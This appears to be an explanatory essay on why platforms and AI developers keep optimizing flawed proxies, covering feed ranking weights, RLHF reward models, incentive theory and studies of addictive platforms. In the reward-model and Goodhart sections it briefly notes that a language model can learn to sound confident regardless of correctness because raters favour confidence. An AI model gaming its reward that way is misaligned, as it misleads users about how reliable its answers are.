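# Why firms optimize for engagement when they know better, and what that means for reward models

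## What are engagement proxies, satisfaction measures and reward models?

Social networks, video sites and other online platforms hold more material than any one person could look at, so software picks and orders what each user sees. Most large platforms rank items mainly by predicted engagement, which is how likely the user is to click on an item, watch it, reply to it or share it. Engagement is convenient to measure because users leave a record of it as they use the platform, without having to be asked anything. But people also click on things they regret seeing, as analysts inside the platforms have documented for years. A firm that ranks by engagement is using a proxy, a measurable quantity that it optimizes in place of what it actually wants.

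Developers of AI chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude also rely on proxies. They train the underlying language models partly on people's judgments about which of two answers is better. They turn those judgments into a numerical score and train the model to produce answers that score higher. In both industries, a firm may keep optimizing a measure after its own research has shown where the measure goes wrong, and the reasons are disputed.

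### How a feed ranks items

X, formerly Twitter, is the easiest platform to describe because it has published much of its code. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, the first release, in 2023, made it the first major social media platform to publish its formula for combining predicted reactions into a score. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) traces what happens in the 2025 version when someone opens the "For You" timeline. The system first gathers about 1,700 candidate posts from accounts the user follows and accounts they don't. Machine-learning models then predict how the user would react to each post. Filters remove posts that are too old, already seen or unsafe, and a last stage mixes the remaining posts with advertisements.

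The ranking itself rests on a weighted sum, which Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, write as

S = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ

Each p is the predicted probability that the viewer takes an action, such as liking or replying, and each w is the weight the platform gives that action. In August 2026, X published a set of current weights. *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* (Hutchinson, 2026) lists 0.5 for a like, about 1 for a repost, 4 for a follow, 5 for a reply and 20 for copying the post's link.

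Suppose the model expects a viewer to like a friend's holiday photo with a probability of 20%, and to repost it or reply to it with a probability of 1% each. For a stranger's provocative claim about an election, it expects a like with a probability of 4%, a repost with 2% and a reply with 6%. (The probabilities are invented; the weights are X's.) Leaving out all other actions, the scores are:

- Photo: 0.5 × 0.20 + 1 × 0.01 + 5 × 0.01 = 0.16
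- Claim: 0.5 × 0.04 + 1 × 0.02 + 5 × 0.06 = 0.34

The claim ranks above the photo, although the viewer is five times as likely to like the photo. If X gave a reply the same weight as a like, 0.5, the photo would rank first, with a score of 0.115 to the claim's 0.07. Only the weight of a reply differs between the two calculations. Li and Gao likewise treat estimating the probabilities as a forecasting task and setting the weights as the platform's judgment. X has changed its weights more than once. A reply had a weight of 13.5 in 2023, and the weight of a like had risen to 0.708 by early December 2026, according to Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, an unofficial reading of the code.

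The weights multiply the predicted probabilities that one viewer will take each action, not the number of likes or replies a post has already collected. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog's walk through the same code, explains that the weights also compensate for rarity, because a rare action needs a large weight before its small probability can affect the ranking. The weights therefore don't show that X considers one reply as good as ten likes. The sum is the core of the system, but platforms add hundreds of adjustments, for instance to push down likely spam or to stop one author from filling the screen.

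### Engagement, retention, satisfaction and quality

People who write about platforms often use "engagement" for everything a firm might count. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) separates the measures more carefully, drawing on a workshop with staff from seven large platforms.

Engagement is what users do with a product, such as clicking, watching, replying or continuing a chat with a chatbot. Retention is whether users keep coming back, which firms track by counting daily active users or sessions. Engagement relates to an item and retention to a person, so engagement can be high even when retention is low, as when someone clicks on ten misleading headlines tonight and deletes the app next month.

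A satisfaction measure records users' answers to questions about a single item ("Is this post worth your time?") or the whole product. It is closer to the user's own view than a click is, but it is still a proxy. Since only a small random sample of users is asked, platforms train models to predict how everyone else would have answered, and can add those predictions to the ranking formula as a separately weighted term. The predictions are rough; one platform at the workshop reported a correlation of around 0.2 between predicted and actual answers. Wording also matters. Participants found it hard to get anything but a 4 or a 5 on a five-point scale, which is why YouTube once offered options running up to "absolutely outstanding".

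A quality score rates an item without regard to who is looking at it. Firms score items for clickbait, spam or toxicity, for example, using paid raters, classifiers trained on the raters' labels or simple rules. Someone at the firm has to decide what counts as good, which makes engineers uneasy. Cunningham (2023) reports in *Ranking by Engagement* that many of them see clicks as users' real preferences and quality scores as paternalism.

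Engagement and retention tend to rise together. In the experiments that Cunningham reviews, people whose feeds rank by engagement typically show 1% to 9% more long-run daily use than people whose feeds put the newest posts first. But the most engaging items are often of low quality, and ranking low-quality items lower often improves retention. The proposed explanation is that engagement captures only the immediate reaction. If shops sold apples purely on looks, customers would get beautiful apples with little taste. A first impression captures most of the value of a joke or a picture, but a news story can be gripping and false, and the reader may not find out until later, if ever.

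Survey answers are also an imperfect measure. In Cunningham's experience they mostly follow engagement, and people often rate misinformation as "informative". Some material, such as nudity or hyper-partisan politics, tends to be engaging, is often what users say they want, and seems to bring them back. Much of this evidence rests on Cunningham's reading, as a former Facebook employee, of leaked and published experiments, and the pattern surely varies between platforms. But it does rule out treating engagement as simply a bad measure and every alternative as an accurate one.

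### Four levels of "maximizing"

Saying that a company "maximizes engagement" can mean several things. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish four levels of objective, two of which depend on experiments. An A/B test gives a changed product to a random set of users and compares them with the rest. A holdout is a group of users from whom the firm withholds a change for months or years to measure the change's long-run effect.

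| Level | What it governs | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|
| Company goal | The headline targets of the firm or a large team | Daily active users, revenue, share of views going to rule-breaking posts |
| Team goal | What a team must achieve, usually over 6 to 12 months, compared with a holdout | Change in daily active users, in items viewed or in quality |
| Launch test | Whether to release a feature, usually after an A/B test of one to two weeks | Change in clicks, in items viewed or in quality |
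| Ranking formula | Which items each user sees first | Predicted probability of a click, predicted quality |

A firm's executives and its teams can pursue different goals. According to Cunningham, executives care most about long-run retention and would give up a substantial amount of engagement to get it. Teams still receive short-term engagement targets, mainly because engagement is easier to measure. These goals can conflict. A change that lowers clicks in its first two weeks but brings people back more often over the following year fails its launch test, even though it improves retention relative to the holdout group, the users who didn't receive it.

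Engineers also can't easily calculate which weights in the formula would produce the most retention. Testing the possible combinations would take many large, long experiments, so firms try only a few. Data from ordinary use is plentiful, but people who reply a lot differ from people who don't in ways unrelated to the feed, which biases estimates based on that data. Cunningham and colleagues found no consensus on the best solution. Even a company that wants to maximize retention may therefore use a formula that produces less of it than another would.

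That kind of error hurts the company, which therefore has a strong reason to correct it. The company may lack that reason when its own goal departs from users' interests. If people open a feed every night and regret it the next morning, the feed still does very well on daily active users, and a holdout that measures only daily active users won't reveal the problem.

### How preferences train a language model

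A language model that has only learned to continue text makes a poor assistant, since it may answer a question and then ramble on. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is one of the standard remedies. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the basic recipe in three steps. Developers first train a model that can follow users' questions. They then collect people's preferences and use them to train a reward model, a second model that scores answers. Finally, the first model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and the developers adjust the first model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

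The preferences usually come as comparisons. A person reads a prompt and two answers, a and b, and picks the better one. To get from such picks to a score, developers commonly use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of choice from 1952:

P(a beats b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)), where sigmoid(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ)

Here r(a) and r(b) are the scores of the two answers. If they are equal, the formula gives each answer a 50% chance of winning. If a scores one point more than b, the chance that a person prefers a is 1 / (1 + e⁻¹) = 1 / 1.368, or about 73%. A gap of two points gives about 88%. The predictions depend only on the gap, so adding ten points to every answer to a prompt would leave them all unchanged, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out. A score of 7 is therefore meaningful only in comparison with the scores of other answers to the same prompt.

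Developers fit the reward model by adjusting it so that its probabilities match people's choices. For each comparison, they compute a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the answer the person chose. The penalty is 0.31 if the model scored the chosen answer one point above the other, and 1.31 if it scored it one point below. Training lowers the average penalty across all comparisons.

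In the last step, the language model learns to produce answers that score highly after subtracting a second penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models* (2025) gives the usual form, in which the drift penalty grows as the trained model makes an answer more probable than the starting model did. Some developers use a shortcut, direct preference optimization, which trains the language model on the same comparisons without building a separate reward model.

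A reward model's score approximates people's preferences, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) stresses that the true value of an answer stays unobserved. The people comparing answers work under instructions and time pressure, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that they may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. Pooling their choices also hides how they disagree. If 73% of raters choose answer a, the best-fitting gap between the two answers' scores is one point, whether every rater was slightly unsure or about a quarter were firmly convinced that a was worse.

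A reward model plays roughly the same role as the ranking formula in a feed, and it too leaves room for the developer's judgment. The developer decides who compares the answers, what instructions they get and how heavily to penalize drift, and can also add signals from users' behaviour, such as a thumbs-up or a further message. Company goals such as revenue and decisions about which candidate model to release still sit above the reward model.

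### Two explanations for a bad proxy

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Cunningham describes how this happens in a feed. Honest publishers pick their most clickable headlines from the true ones, while dishonest publishers can pick from all conceivable headlines, so the top of a ranking by clicks fills up with falsehoods. Something similar can happen when a language model is trained, even without dishonesty. If raters tend to favour a confident tone, sounding confident raises the model's score whether or not its answer is right.

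A firm might keep such a measure anyway for one of two reasons. With a mistaken proxy, the firm wrongly believes that the measure tracks what users value or the firm's own long-run interest. With a chosen proxy, the firm knows that the measure departs from what users value but keeps it because doing so is profitable. Either kind can produce the same feed or chatbot, so telling them apart requires evidence about what the firm knew and how it acted.

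## How can a mistaken proxy be told apart from a chosen one?

Whether a firm has mistaken its proxy or chosen it depends on how the proxy relates to user value and profit. User value is what a person gets out of the product, as they would judge it on reflection. Profit is what the firm earns from that person for as long as they stay.

Engagement, profit and users' welfare often rise and fall together, and the dispute is about cases where they don't. In those cases, a firm has good reason to correct a proxy that loses it money, but perhaps no reason to correct one that harms only its users.

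"The firm knows" is imprecise, because an analyst may have found that a ranking drives people away while the executive who approves launches has never heard of the finding. Telling a mistaken proxy from a chosen one requires knowing what the people who could change the ranking believed when they made the decision.

### Four cases

| Case | What the decision-makers believe | What would lead them to change the proxy |
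|---|---|---|
| Misjudgement | The proxy tracks user value or long-run profit, though in fact it doesn't | Evidence that it doesn't |
| No better measure | The proxy is flawed, but so is every alternative they have | A usable alternative |
| Informed choice | The proxy departs from user value, and keeping it pays | A change in what pays |
| Stranded knowledge | The proxy is fine, though colleagues know otherwise | Hearing from those colleagues |

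A proxy is purely mistaken when a firm adopts it only through misjudgement. For example, a news app might rank by clicks because its managers take a click as a sign of interest. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) shows that this inference can fail when people act on impulse.

A firm with no better measure isn't mistaken, but it hasn't really chosen the gap between proxy and user value either. Cunningham gives the lack of a better measure as one reason Facebook was slow to improve the quality of its feed. Predicting engagement was a well-defined technical problem with a record of success, while judging quality was open-ended and hard to validate. A firm in this position would switch if it had a measure that worked, but a firm that wouldn't switch can give the same excuse, which makes it hard for an outsider to tell them apart.

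A chosen proxy is one a firm uses knowing its flaws, and the reason needn't be advertising revenue. Cunningham describes platforms that want less hateful or hyper-partisan material but don't want to be seen judging it. Some therefore demote posts with certain sharing patterns that tend to accompany such material. They could identify the material more accurately by feeding those patterns into a classifier and ranking by its output, but they avoid this partly because the cruder proxy spares them an argument about politics.

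The hardest case to classify is stranded knowledge, where someone in the firm knows the proxy is flawed but the executive responsible for it doesn't. An internal report proves that somebody knew, so the proxy looks like an informed choice from outside, even if the executive never saw the report and was simply mistaken. But executives sometimes arrange not to see reports, and then they made their choice earlier, when they decided who reports what to whom.

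A firm can pass through several of these cases. It may adopt clicks in good faith, learn from a year-long holdout that clicks are a misleading measure, and then keep them because the alternative would cost too much. The labels therefore fit a decision made on a particular date better than they fit a company.

### An example with two rankings

In an invented example, an app can use either of two rankings. Under ranking A, people spend 60 minutes a day on the app, and 5% of them leave each month, a rate called churn. Ranking B is better for users, but they spend only 50 minutes a day. Ads bring in $0.001 a minute, so over a 30-day month each user brings in $1.80 under A and $1.50 under B. If the same share of users leaves every month, the average stay is one divided by that share, or 1 / 0.05 = 20 months under A. The firm doesn't yet know how much B would reduce churn.

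| | Ranking A | Ranking B, if churn is 4% | Ranking B, if churn is 4.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly ad revenue per user | $1.80 | $1.50 | $1.50 |
| Average stay in months | 20 | 25 | 22.2 |
| Lifetime ad revenue | $36.00 | $37.50 | $33.33 |
| Lifetime revenue from a flat $10 monthly subscription | $200 | $250 | $222 |

If churn under B is 4%, B earns more over a user's lifetime, and only a short-sighted or misinformed firm picks A. If churn is 4.5%, a fully informed firm that wants revenue picks A, although its users would still be better off with B. The break-even churn rate is 1.50 / 36, or about 4.17%. Users spend a sixth fewer minutes under B, so churn must be a sixth lower for B to earn as much as A.

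A flat subscription removes that hurdle. The firm earns $10 whether a user spends 50 or 60 minutes a day, so any reduction in churn is a gain, and B is better in both columns. This assumes that paying users leave at the same rates as non-paying users, which is unlikely to be exactly true. It also ignores the cost of serving each minute, which matters more for chatbots than for feeds.

Even the 4% case is less clear-cut than it looks in the table. Over the first twelve months, A earns $16.55 per user and B earns $14.52. B doesn't catch up until the 62nd month. If the firm discounts future revenue by 1% a month, or about 13% a year, the two rankings come out exactly equal. A young company that is short of cash could therefore pick A knowing the churn figures. Whether that choice is short-sighted or just reflects expensive capital is partly a matter of taste.

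The firm may also struggle to find out which column it is in, because users' behavior in the first month may not predict their behavior in the twentieth. A large platform has enough users to measure the short-term effect precisely. With about 90,000 users in each group, a one-month experiment would measure the difference in churn to within roughly 0.2 percentage points either way. But slower effects can be much larger. In *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising*, Goli, Huang and colleagues (2024) assigned almost 35 million listeners of the music service Pandora to nine groups, which heard different amounts of advertising for 21 months. Listeners were about three times as sensitive to the ads as a much shorter experiment would have suggested. If users of the invented app react as slowly, the firm could run a careful one-month test, interpret it correctly and still pick the wrong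 ranking.

### What outsiders can look for

The most direct evidence that a proxy was mistaken is that the firm changes it after seeing the results. Google's search-ads team describes such a change in detail in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015). The team wanted to know whether people who see many ads, or poor ones, learn to ignore them. The immediate effect of showing more ads is so much larger than the effect of this learning that even a small seasonal shift can hide the learning. So the team gave one group of users the changed version, typically for about three months, and then showed everyone identical pages. Any remaining difference in clicking had to come from what people had learned.

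The learning was strong on smartphones, and over two years Google cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half. Hohnhold and his co-authors remark that short tests might have supported the idea that more ads mean more money, but long-term results did not. This suggests that the earlier, heavier ad load was a misjudgement.

The cut was also good for business, so it would be less reasonable to conclude that Google put its users first. Google was like the app whose churn falls to 4%, where the same change benefits both users and the firm. To learn what a firm does when those interests conflict, we need a case like the 4.5% column, in which the firm knows that a change would help users but cost it money.

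When a firm keeps using a proxy after research shows it is flawed, its executives may have preferred the money, but they may also have doubted the finding, never received it, or had no workable replacement. Ruling out these other explanations takes a dated record of who saw the result and which alternatives were ready at the time.

Another approach is to see whether the firm's choice changes when its source of revenue does. If a firm keeps ranking A because advertisers pay by the minute, it should be less inclined to keep A when it starts selling subscriptions. Sun and Zhu (2013), in *Ad Revenue and Content Commercialization*, studied a change in payment on Sina, a Chinese web portal that hosted blogs. In September 2007, Sina announced that it would run ads on participating blogs and give the bloggers half of the revenue. Sun and Zhu compared 4,200 bloggers who joined with 26,974 who didn't,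 using 4.4 million posts. Relative to the others, those who joined increased their share of popular content by about 13 percentage points. Around half of the increase came from a shift towards the stock market, celebrities and salacious material.

The payment seems to have caused the shift, although Sun and Zhu had to use several statistical methods because the bloggers chose whether to join. The quality of the participants' posts also rose relative to those of other bloggers. So a change in payment can show that money drives a choice without showing that the choice is bad for readers.

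Whole firms are harder to compare, because there are few of them and subscription services attract different customers from free ones. The way a firm earns money also affects what it learns. A cancelled subscription is a clear sign of dissatisfaction on a known date, whereas a bored user of a free feed may drift away over several months. A subscription firm might therefore drop a bad proxy sooner only because it found out sooner, and an outsider could mistake the slower firm's ignorance for greed.

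Another clue is who the gap harms. If the proxy loses the firm customers or advertisers, it is hard to explain why a profit-seeking firm would knowingly choose it. If the harm is users' lost sleep, or falls on people who have never opened the app, the firm may not see it in its accounts for years. The firm then has a motive to keep the proxy, but it may still not know about the gap. Who gains inside the firm also matters. A manager whose bonus depends on this half-year's minutes does better under ranking A even in the 4% case, when the shareholders do worse.

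Finally, if managers bury a finding from the firm's own research, someone presumably understood it and expected outsiders to object. But the finding may not have influenced the ranking. Lawyers worry about damaging documents whether or not the research in them is sound, and firms keep most experiments private to avoid helping competitors.

Research that a firm never carried out is ambiguous evidence of whether it chose its proxy knowingly, since a long holdout is slow and costly and the firm may have expected to learn little from it. The evidence is stronger if the firm routinely runs year-long holdouts to measure revenue but cancels the one in which it would survey users about regret, because cost is then a poor explanation. Even so, the cancellation shows only that managers feared the answer, and they may have been wrong about what it was.

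Internal documents can mislead as well. According to Cunningham, Facebook's News Feed engineers had instructions in 2020 to avoid words such as "trust", "quality" and "authority" and to refer only to users' preferences. In memos from that period, they would therefore have cited user preference even for changes made for other reasons.

### Rewarding only what the firm can measure

When executives know that engagement is a flawed measure but can't measure quality well, rewarding teams for engagement can be worse than offering no bonus at all. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) explain why in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*.

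Holmström and Milgrom's "Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses" (1991) begins with a dispute about teachers' pay. Paying teachers by their students' test scores gives them a reason to work harder on the basic skills in the test, but also a reason to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and clear writing, which standardized tests barely capture. Opponents of the scheme argued that a fixed wage would be better, and the paper's model supports them under certain assumptions.

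In the model, an employer hires a worker who divides attention among several tasks. The more attention the worker gives one task, the harder it becomes to attend to the others. The employer pays a fixed wage plus a bonus proportional to whatever it can measure, possibly with error. Crucially, the worker is content to work up to some number of hours without a bonus, and to divide that time as the employer asks.

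Suppose one task can't be measured and the whole job is worthless without it. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's example, a builder is renovating a house, and the owner can check the builder's punctuality but not their care or helpful advice. The best bonus for punctuality is then zero. Any positive bonus makes an hour spent on punctuality worth more to the builder than an hour spent on care, so the builder spends no time on care. With a fixed wage, the builder is willing to do both. The best bonus is still zero even if the owner can measure punctuality perfectly and the builder doesn't mind risk.

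When the tasks compete less fiercely, the best bonus may be small instead of zero. If risk plays no part, the model gives

bonus = V₁ − V₂ × s

Here V₁ is the value to the employer of an extra unit of measured work, and V₂ is the same for unmeasured work. The last term, s, is how much unmeasured work the worker drops for each extra unit of measured work. Suppose a unit of work on engagement is worth $1 to a platform, a unit of work on quality is worth $1.50, and each extra unit of engagement work displaces 0.6 units of quality work. The best bonus is then $1 − $1.50 × 0.6 = $0.10 per unit of engagement work, a tenth of what that work alone is worth. If the displacement were 0.8 units, the formula would give −$0.20, and the platform should penalize its team for raising engagement.

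This undercuts the defence that firms target engagement because it is easy to measure and quality isn't. Even if that is true, in the model it is a reason to reward engagement weakly. If executives believed that unmeasured quality was vital to long-run profit, they would tie little pay or promotion to clicks. Where they tie a lot to clicks, either they have designed the incentives badly or they think that neglecting quality costs the firm little. The second explanation would suggest an informed choice, but a bonus scheme alone can't establish that.

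Some evidence suggests that businesses do weaken incentives in this way. Holmstrom and Milgrom point to fast-food chains. Franchisees, who own their restaurants, paid royalties of at most 10% of sales and kept the rest. Managers of near-identical restaurants owned by the chain typically received no explicit bonus for sales or profit. The proposed explanation is that an owner suffers if the restaurant runs down, while a manager with a large sales bonus could let it run down and then leave.

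In a further version of the model, the employer does best to split up the work, giving one worker all the tasks that are easy to measure, with strong bonuses, and another worker the rest, with weaker ones. A platform with separate teams for growth and quality does roughly this. But Holmstrom and Milgrom caution that some tasks can't be separated, such as speed and care on a production line. Ranking posts is probably a similar case, since both teams would be adjusting the order of the same posts.

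An important limit of the model is that V₂ measures only the value of quality to the employer. If poor quality hurts users but not profit, V₂ is zero, and the best bonus for engagement is as large as if quality didn't exist.

### When platforms compete for attention

In *Addictive Platforms*, Ichihashi and Kim (2022) model platforms that know exactly how each design affects people and lower quality on purpose when doing so is profitable.

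Each platform is free to use, earns money in proportion to the time people spend on it, and chooses how "addictive" to be. Here, a more addictive platform is one that is less worth joining but makes each further minute more tempting once someone has joined. Endless scrolling and intrusive notifications are examples of addictive features. Users see how addictive each platform is, join as many as they like, and then divide a limited amount of time among them. Making a platform more addictive therefore wins more time from those who join but, beyond some point, puts people off joining.

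For an illustration, Ichihashi and Kim let a user get a benefit of 1 − e^−(a−d) from a platform, where a is the time spent and d is the addictiveness, and let each unit of time cost the user 0.5. Solving the model for two different limits on the user's total time gives these results:

| Time available | Number of platforms | Addictiveness of each | User's net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1 | 0 | 0.15 |
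| 0.6 | 2 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| 1.0 | 1 | 0.31 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 2 | 0.16 | 0.07 |

When time is scarce, a lone platform has no reason to be addictive, because the user already spends all of their time on it. With two platforms, each can take time from the other, so both become more addictive. The total time stays at 0.6, neither platform ends up with more than half of it, and the user loses about a quarter of the benefit.

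When users have more time to give, the comparison reverses. A lone platform raises its addictiveness until the user is on the verge of not joining. Competing platforms have to hold back, because a user who is fed up with one can spend the time on another. Ichihashi and Kim prove this pattern in general for very scarce and very plentiful attention; in between, competition can either raise or lower addictiveness. Adding platforms has much the same effect as making time scarcer. *Algorithmic Content Selection and the Impact of User Disengagement* (2024) gives a similar example, in which Instagram's best policy becomes more addictive once its rivals' content does.

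If making a product addictive is costly enough, competition makes products so addictive that all the platforms would earn more under a common cap on addictiveness. But a platform that held back alone would lose users' time to the others. Executives could therefore sincerely deplore the engagement race in internal emails and still be making an informed choice to stay in it. A limit on users' total time wouldn't stop the race, because the platforms would still compete for the time allowed.

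In the model, if platforms earn only a fixed price regardless of time spent, they all set addictiveness to zero, because a better product lets them charge more. But users aren't necessarily better off. In the example with two platforms and 0.6 units of time, each platform would charge about 0.07, leaving the user with a net benefit of 0.08, compared with 0.11 when the platforms were free and slightly addictive. Ichihashi and Kim prove that users do worse under pricing whenever two or more platforms compete for a fixed total amount of time and users give up nothing by spending it. This is because a platform can take only as much from a user as the user would lose by dropping it. A user loses relatively little by dropping one addictive platform, because they get good value from spending the freed time on the other.

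All of this assumes that users foresee how addictive a platform will be. Ichihashi and Kim justify the assumption with a person whose long-term self decides which platforms to join, knowing that a more impulsive self will decide how long to stay. Many people surely join without that foresight, and then the risk of losing sign-ups restrains platforms less. Acemoglu, Huttenlocher and colleagues (2025), in *Online Business Models, Digital Ads, and User Welfare*, model a different kind of naivety, in which some users think ads are more informative than they are. They find that welfare is lower when a platform is funded by advertising than by subscriptions. So economists' models are more consistent on how advertising distorts a product than on whether users would be better off paying for it.

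Many platforms offer both a free version with ads and a paid version, as YouTube does. Ichihashi, Jeon and Kim (2026) find in *Mechanism Design for Ad-Supported Platforms* that such a platform invests less in content quality as advertising becomes more profitable. Their argument does not rely on addiction. When ads are more profitable, the platform has more reason to serve people who would pay little or nothing. But improving the content those people get makes the cheap version more attractive to people who would otherwise have paid, which reduces what the platform can charge them. In one of their examples, quality falls steadily as revenue per ad rises, until the platform drops it to the minimum and gives the product away.

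The finding doesn't hold in every model. Ichihashi and his co-authors note that in an earlier model by Choi and Jeon, where all consumers are alike, mixed platforms lean towards consumers instead. More advertising doesn't always hurt users on balance, either. In another example in the 2026 paper, which holds content quality fixed, ads make consumers worse off on average when each ad earns little, but better off once each ad earns enough, because the platform then opens its content to people a subscription would have shut out.

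## Could firms simply have misread what users want?

Ichihashi and Kim's platforms know exactly how each design affects people. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan instead imagine a platform that wants its users to be as well off as possible but can see only what they do.

Such a platform has to infer what people want from what they choose. Economists call this the revealed-preference assumption. It is often sensible, but it fails when people choose things they don't want. In the paper's example, a party guest absent-mindedly eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. A host who assumes the guest is enjoying them will refill the bowl, though the guest may be hoping that someone moves it out of reach. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably have been right.

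### Two selves in one session

The model splits each user into an impulsive self and a reflective self. The user sees a stream of items, such as posts or videos, and four numbers determine how the session goes:

- v is the average value of an item to the reflective self, for as long as that self wants more.
- W is what the user would gain by spending the same time elsewhere.
- q, the "span", is the chance after each item that the reflective self still wants more.
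- p, the "moreishness", is the chance that an item hooks the impulsive self, which then goes straight on to the next one.

A session has two phases. At first the reflective self enjoys the items. This lasts for 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each brings a net gain of v − W. Then the reflective self has had enough, but it can't leave until an item fails to hook the impulsive self. The second phase lasts for p/(1 − p) items on average, and each costs the user W, the value of whatever they could have been doing instead. Adding the phases gives

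utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

The reflective self also decides whether to open the app, and it foresees both phases when it does. If the utility would be negative, the user stays away and the session length is zero.

With v = 3 and W = 1, the formulas give these results:

| Content | p | q | Session length in items | User's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
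| Starting point | 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 4 |
| Holds the reflective self's interest for longer | 0 | 0.8 | 5 | 10 |
| More moreish | 0.75 | 0.5 | 5 | 1 |
| More moreish still | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 0 |
| Slightly beyond that | 0.81 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

In both the second and third rows, the platform sees sessions grow from two items to five. But the user's utility has more than doubled in one case and fallen by three quarters in the other. A platform that looks only at session length can't tell which change it has made.

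At p = 0.8, sessions are as long as moreishness can make them, and the user gets nothing out of them. If the content becomes slightly more moreish, the user quits. Kleinberg and his co-authors prove that whenever a platform can change only moreishness, the content that produces the longest sessions gives the user zero utility. The firm would see engagement climb steadily until a heavy user quit "cold turkey", with no warning in the session data.

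Moreish content isn't always bad, since a gripping video may also be a better one. Suppose v rises with p, so that v = 3 + p, while q stays at 0.5. Utility then grows until p is about 0.29 and falls back to zero at about 0.85. Session length keeps growing until p is about 0.85, so engagement is a good guide to utility only up to about 0.29.

Even when users aren't impulsive, maximizing engagement can also fail to maximize their utility if the most engaging content has a longer span but a lower value. For example, a long series of instructional videos can keep people watching when they would have been happier with one short video. But if no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly the same value, maximizing engagement is close to the best a platform can do for its users.

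Kleinberg and his co-authors conclude that the problem "runs deeper" than any platform's incentives. Someone who built a browser plug-in purely to help users would make the same error if it re-ranked their feeds by their past behavior. This is convincing as a claim about what could happen. But the model assumes good intentions, and a platform without them could produce the same table. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) keeps the two selves but lets the platform profit from longer sessions. In one example, a listener wants calm music for work, but other music keeps them listening for longer. If they listen to ten tracks of the other music but only four of calm music, they would have to turn down the other music more than 60% of the time before calm music became more profitable for the platform.

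### When creators respond to the ranking

Kleinberg's platform picks from content that already exists, but people also make content with the ranking in mind. In *Clickbait vs. Quality*, Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024) model creators who choose how much to invest in quality and how much to rely on tricks such as sensational headlines. Both raise engagement, but tricks do so with less effort and make users worse off, while quality benefits them. The platform shows each user the most engaging item they would still find worth their time, and creators earn only when the platform shows their work.

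Suppose an item made with no effort is worth 1 to every user, a unit of quality adds 1, a unit of tricks subtracts 1, and tricks are free. A creator who invests nothing in quality can add one unit of tricks before users refuse the item. A creator who invests half a unit can add one and a half. Competition pushes both to add as many tricks as users will accept, so users get nothing from either item. If the platform recommended items at random, creators would have no reason to invest in quality or add tricks, and every user would get 1.

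In this example, ranking by engagement is worse for users than not ranking at all. Immorlica and colleagues prove that this holds whenever all users are equally tolerant of tricks and find even content that took no effort to make worth having. When there are two kinds of user, either method can be better for users.

The example also implies that better items carry more tricks. To check this, Immorlica and colleagues used a survey in which 1,730 people rated tweets from their own Twitter feeds. The researchers counted anger as a trick and likes as a sign of quality. Tweets whose authors seemed angrier had more likes, but the correlation was only 0.13 in the engagement-ranked feed. Likes are also a doubtful measure of quality, because they are a form of engagement, and the data would look the same if anger simply attracted likes.

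Ranking by engagement can even reduce engagement. If users differ enough in how much clickbait they tolerate, no single item can attract them all, so each creator aims at a single group. A small group is worth little, so creators invest little in quality, and people may end up engaging less than if the platform had ranked by quality. A firm that cared only about advertising revenue would then be using the wrong measure. But when users are all alike, ranking by engagement produces at least as much engagement as ranking by quality. Platforms also can't observe quality directly, although Immorlica and colleagues suggest that a rough measure based on users' feedback might be good enough.

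An ordinary A/B test would miss this loss, because creators make the same posts for everyone and tailor them to the ranking that most people see. Both test groups therefore draw on the same supply of posts, and ranking by engagement does better in the test as long as its predictions are accurate. A firm could run a holdout for years without learning what creators would have made under a different ranking. I think this is the best argument that an honest and competent firm could stay mistaken for a long time.

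### What happened when people left Facebook

If engagement misleads firms in the way Kleinberg's model suggests, some heavy users should feel better after they stop. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2019) tested this with a randomized experiment before the 2018 American midterm elections. They recruited Facebook users through advertisements and asked for the smallest payment they would accept to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. A computer then revealed an offer to each of 2,743 people. Anyone whose minimum was below the offer received the full offer for deactivating, so nobody could gain by misstating their minimum.

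Almost all offers were either $102 or nothing, assigned at random. The researchers compared these two groups among the 61% of people who would have accepted less than $102. They checked participants' profile pages regularly, and more than 90% of those paid to leave did so.

Leaving Facebook freed up about an hour a day, and people spent more time watching television alone and seeing friends and family. Their well-being index rose by 0.09 standard deviations, about 25% to 40% of the typical effect of self-help programs and therapy. About 80% said the break had been good for them. They also knew less about the news and held less polarized political views. A few weeks after the experiment, they reported using the Facebook app for about 12 minutes a day less than the control group. But among iPhone users who read the figure off their phones, the drop was less than half as large and not statistically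 significant.

Even so, people wanted a lot of money to leave Facebook for four weeks. Allcott and colleagues found a median price of $100 and a mean of $180 after weighting the sample to resemble American Facebook users. Taking the break lowered the price people wanted for another four weeks off by at most 14%.

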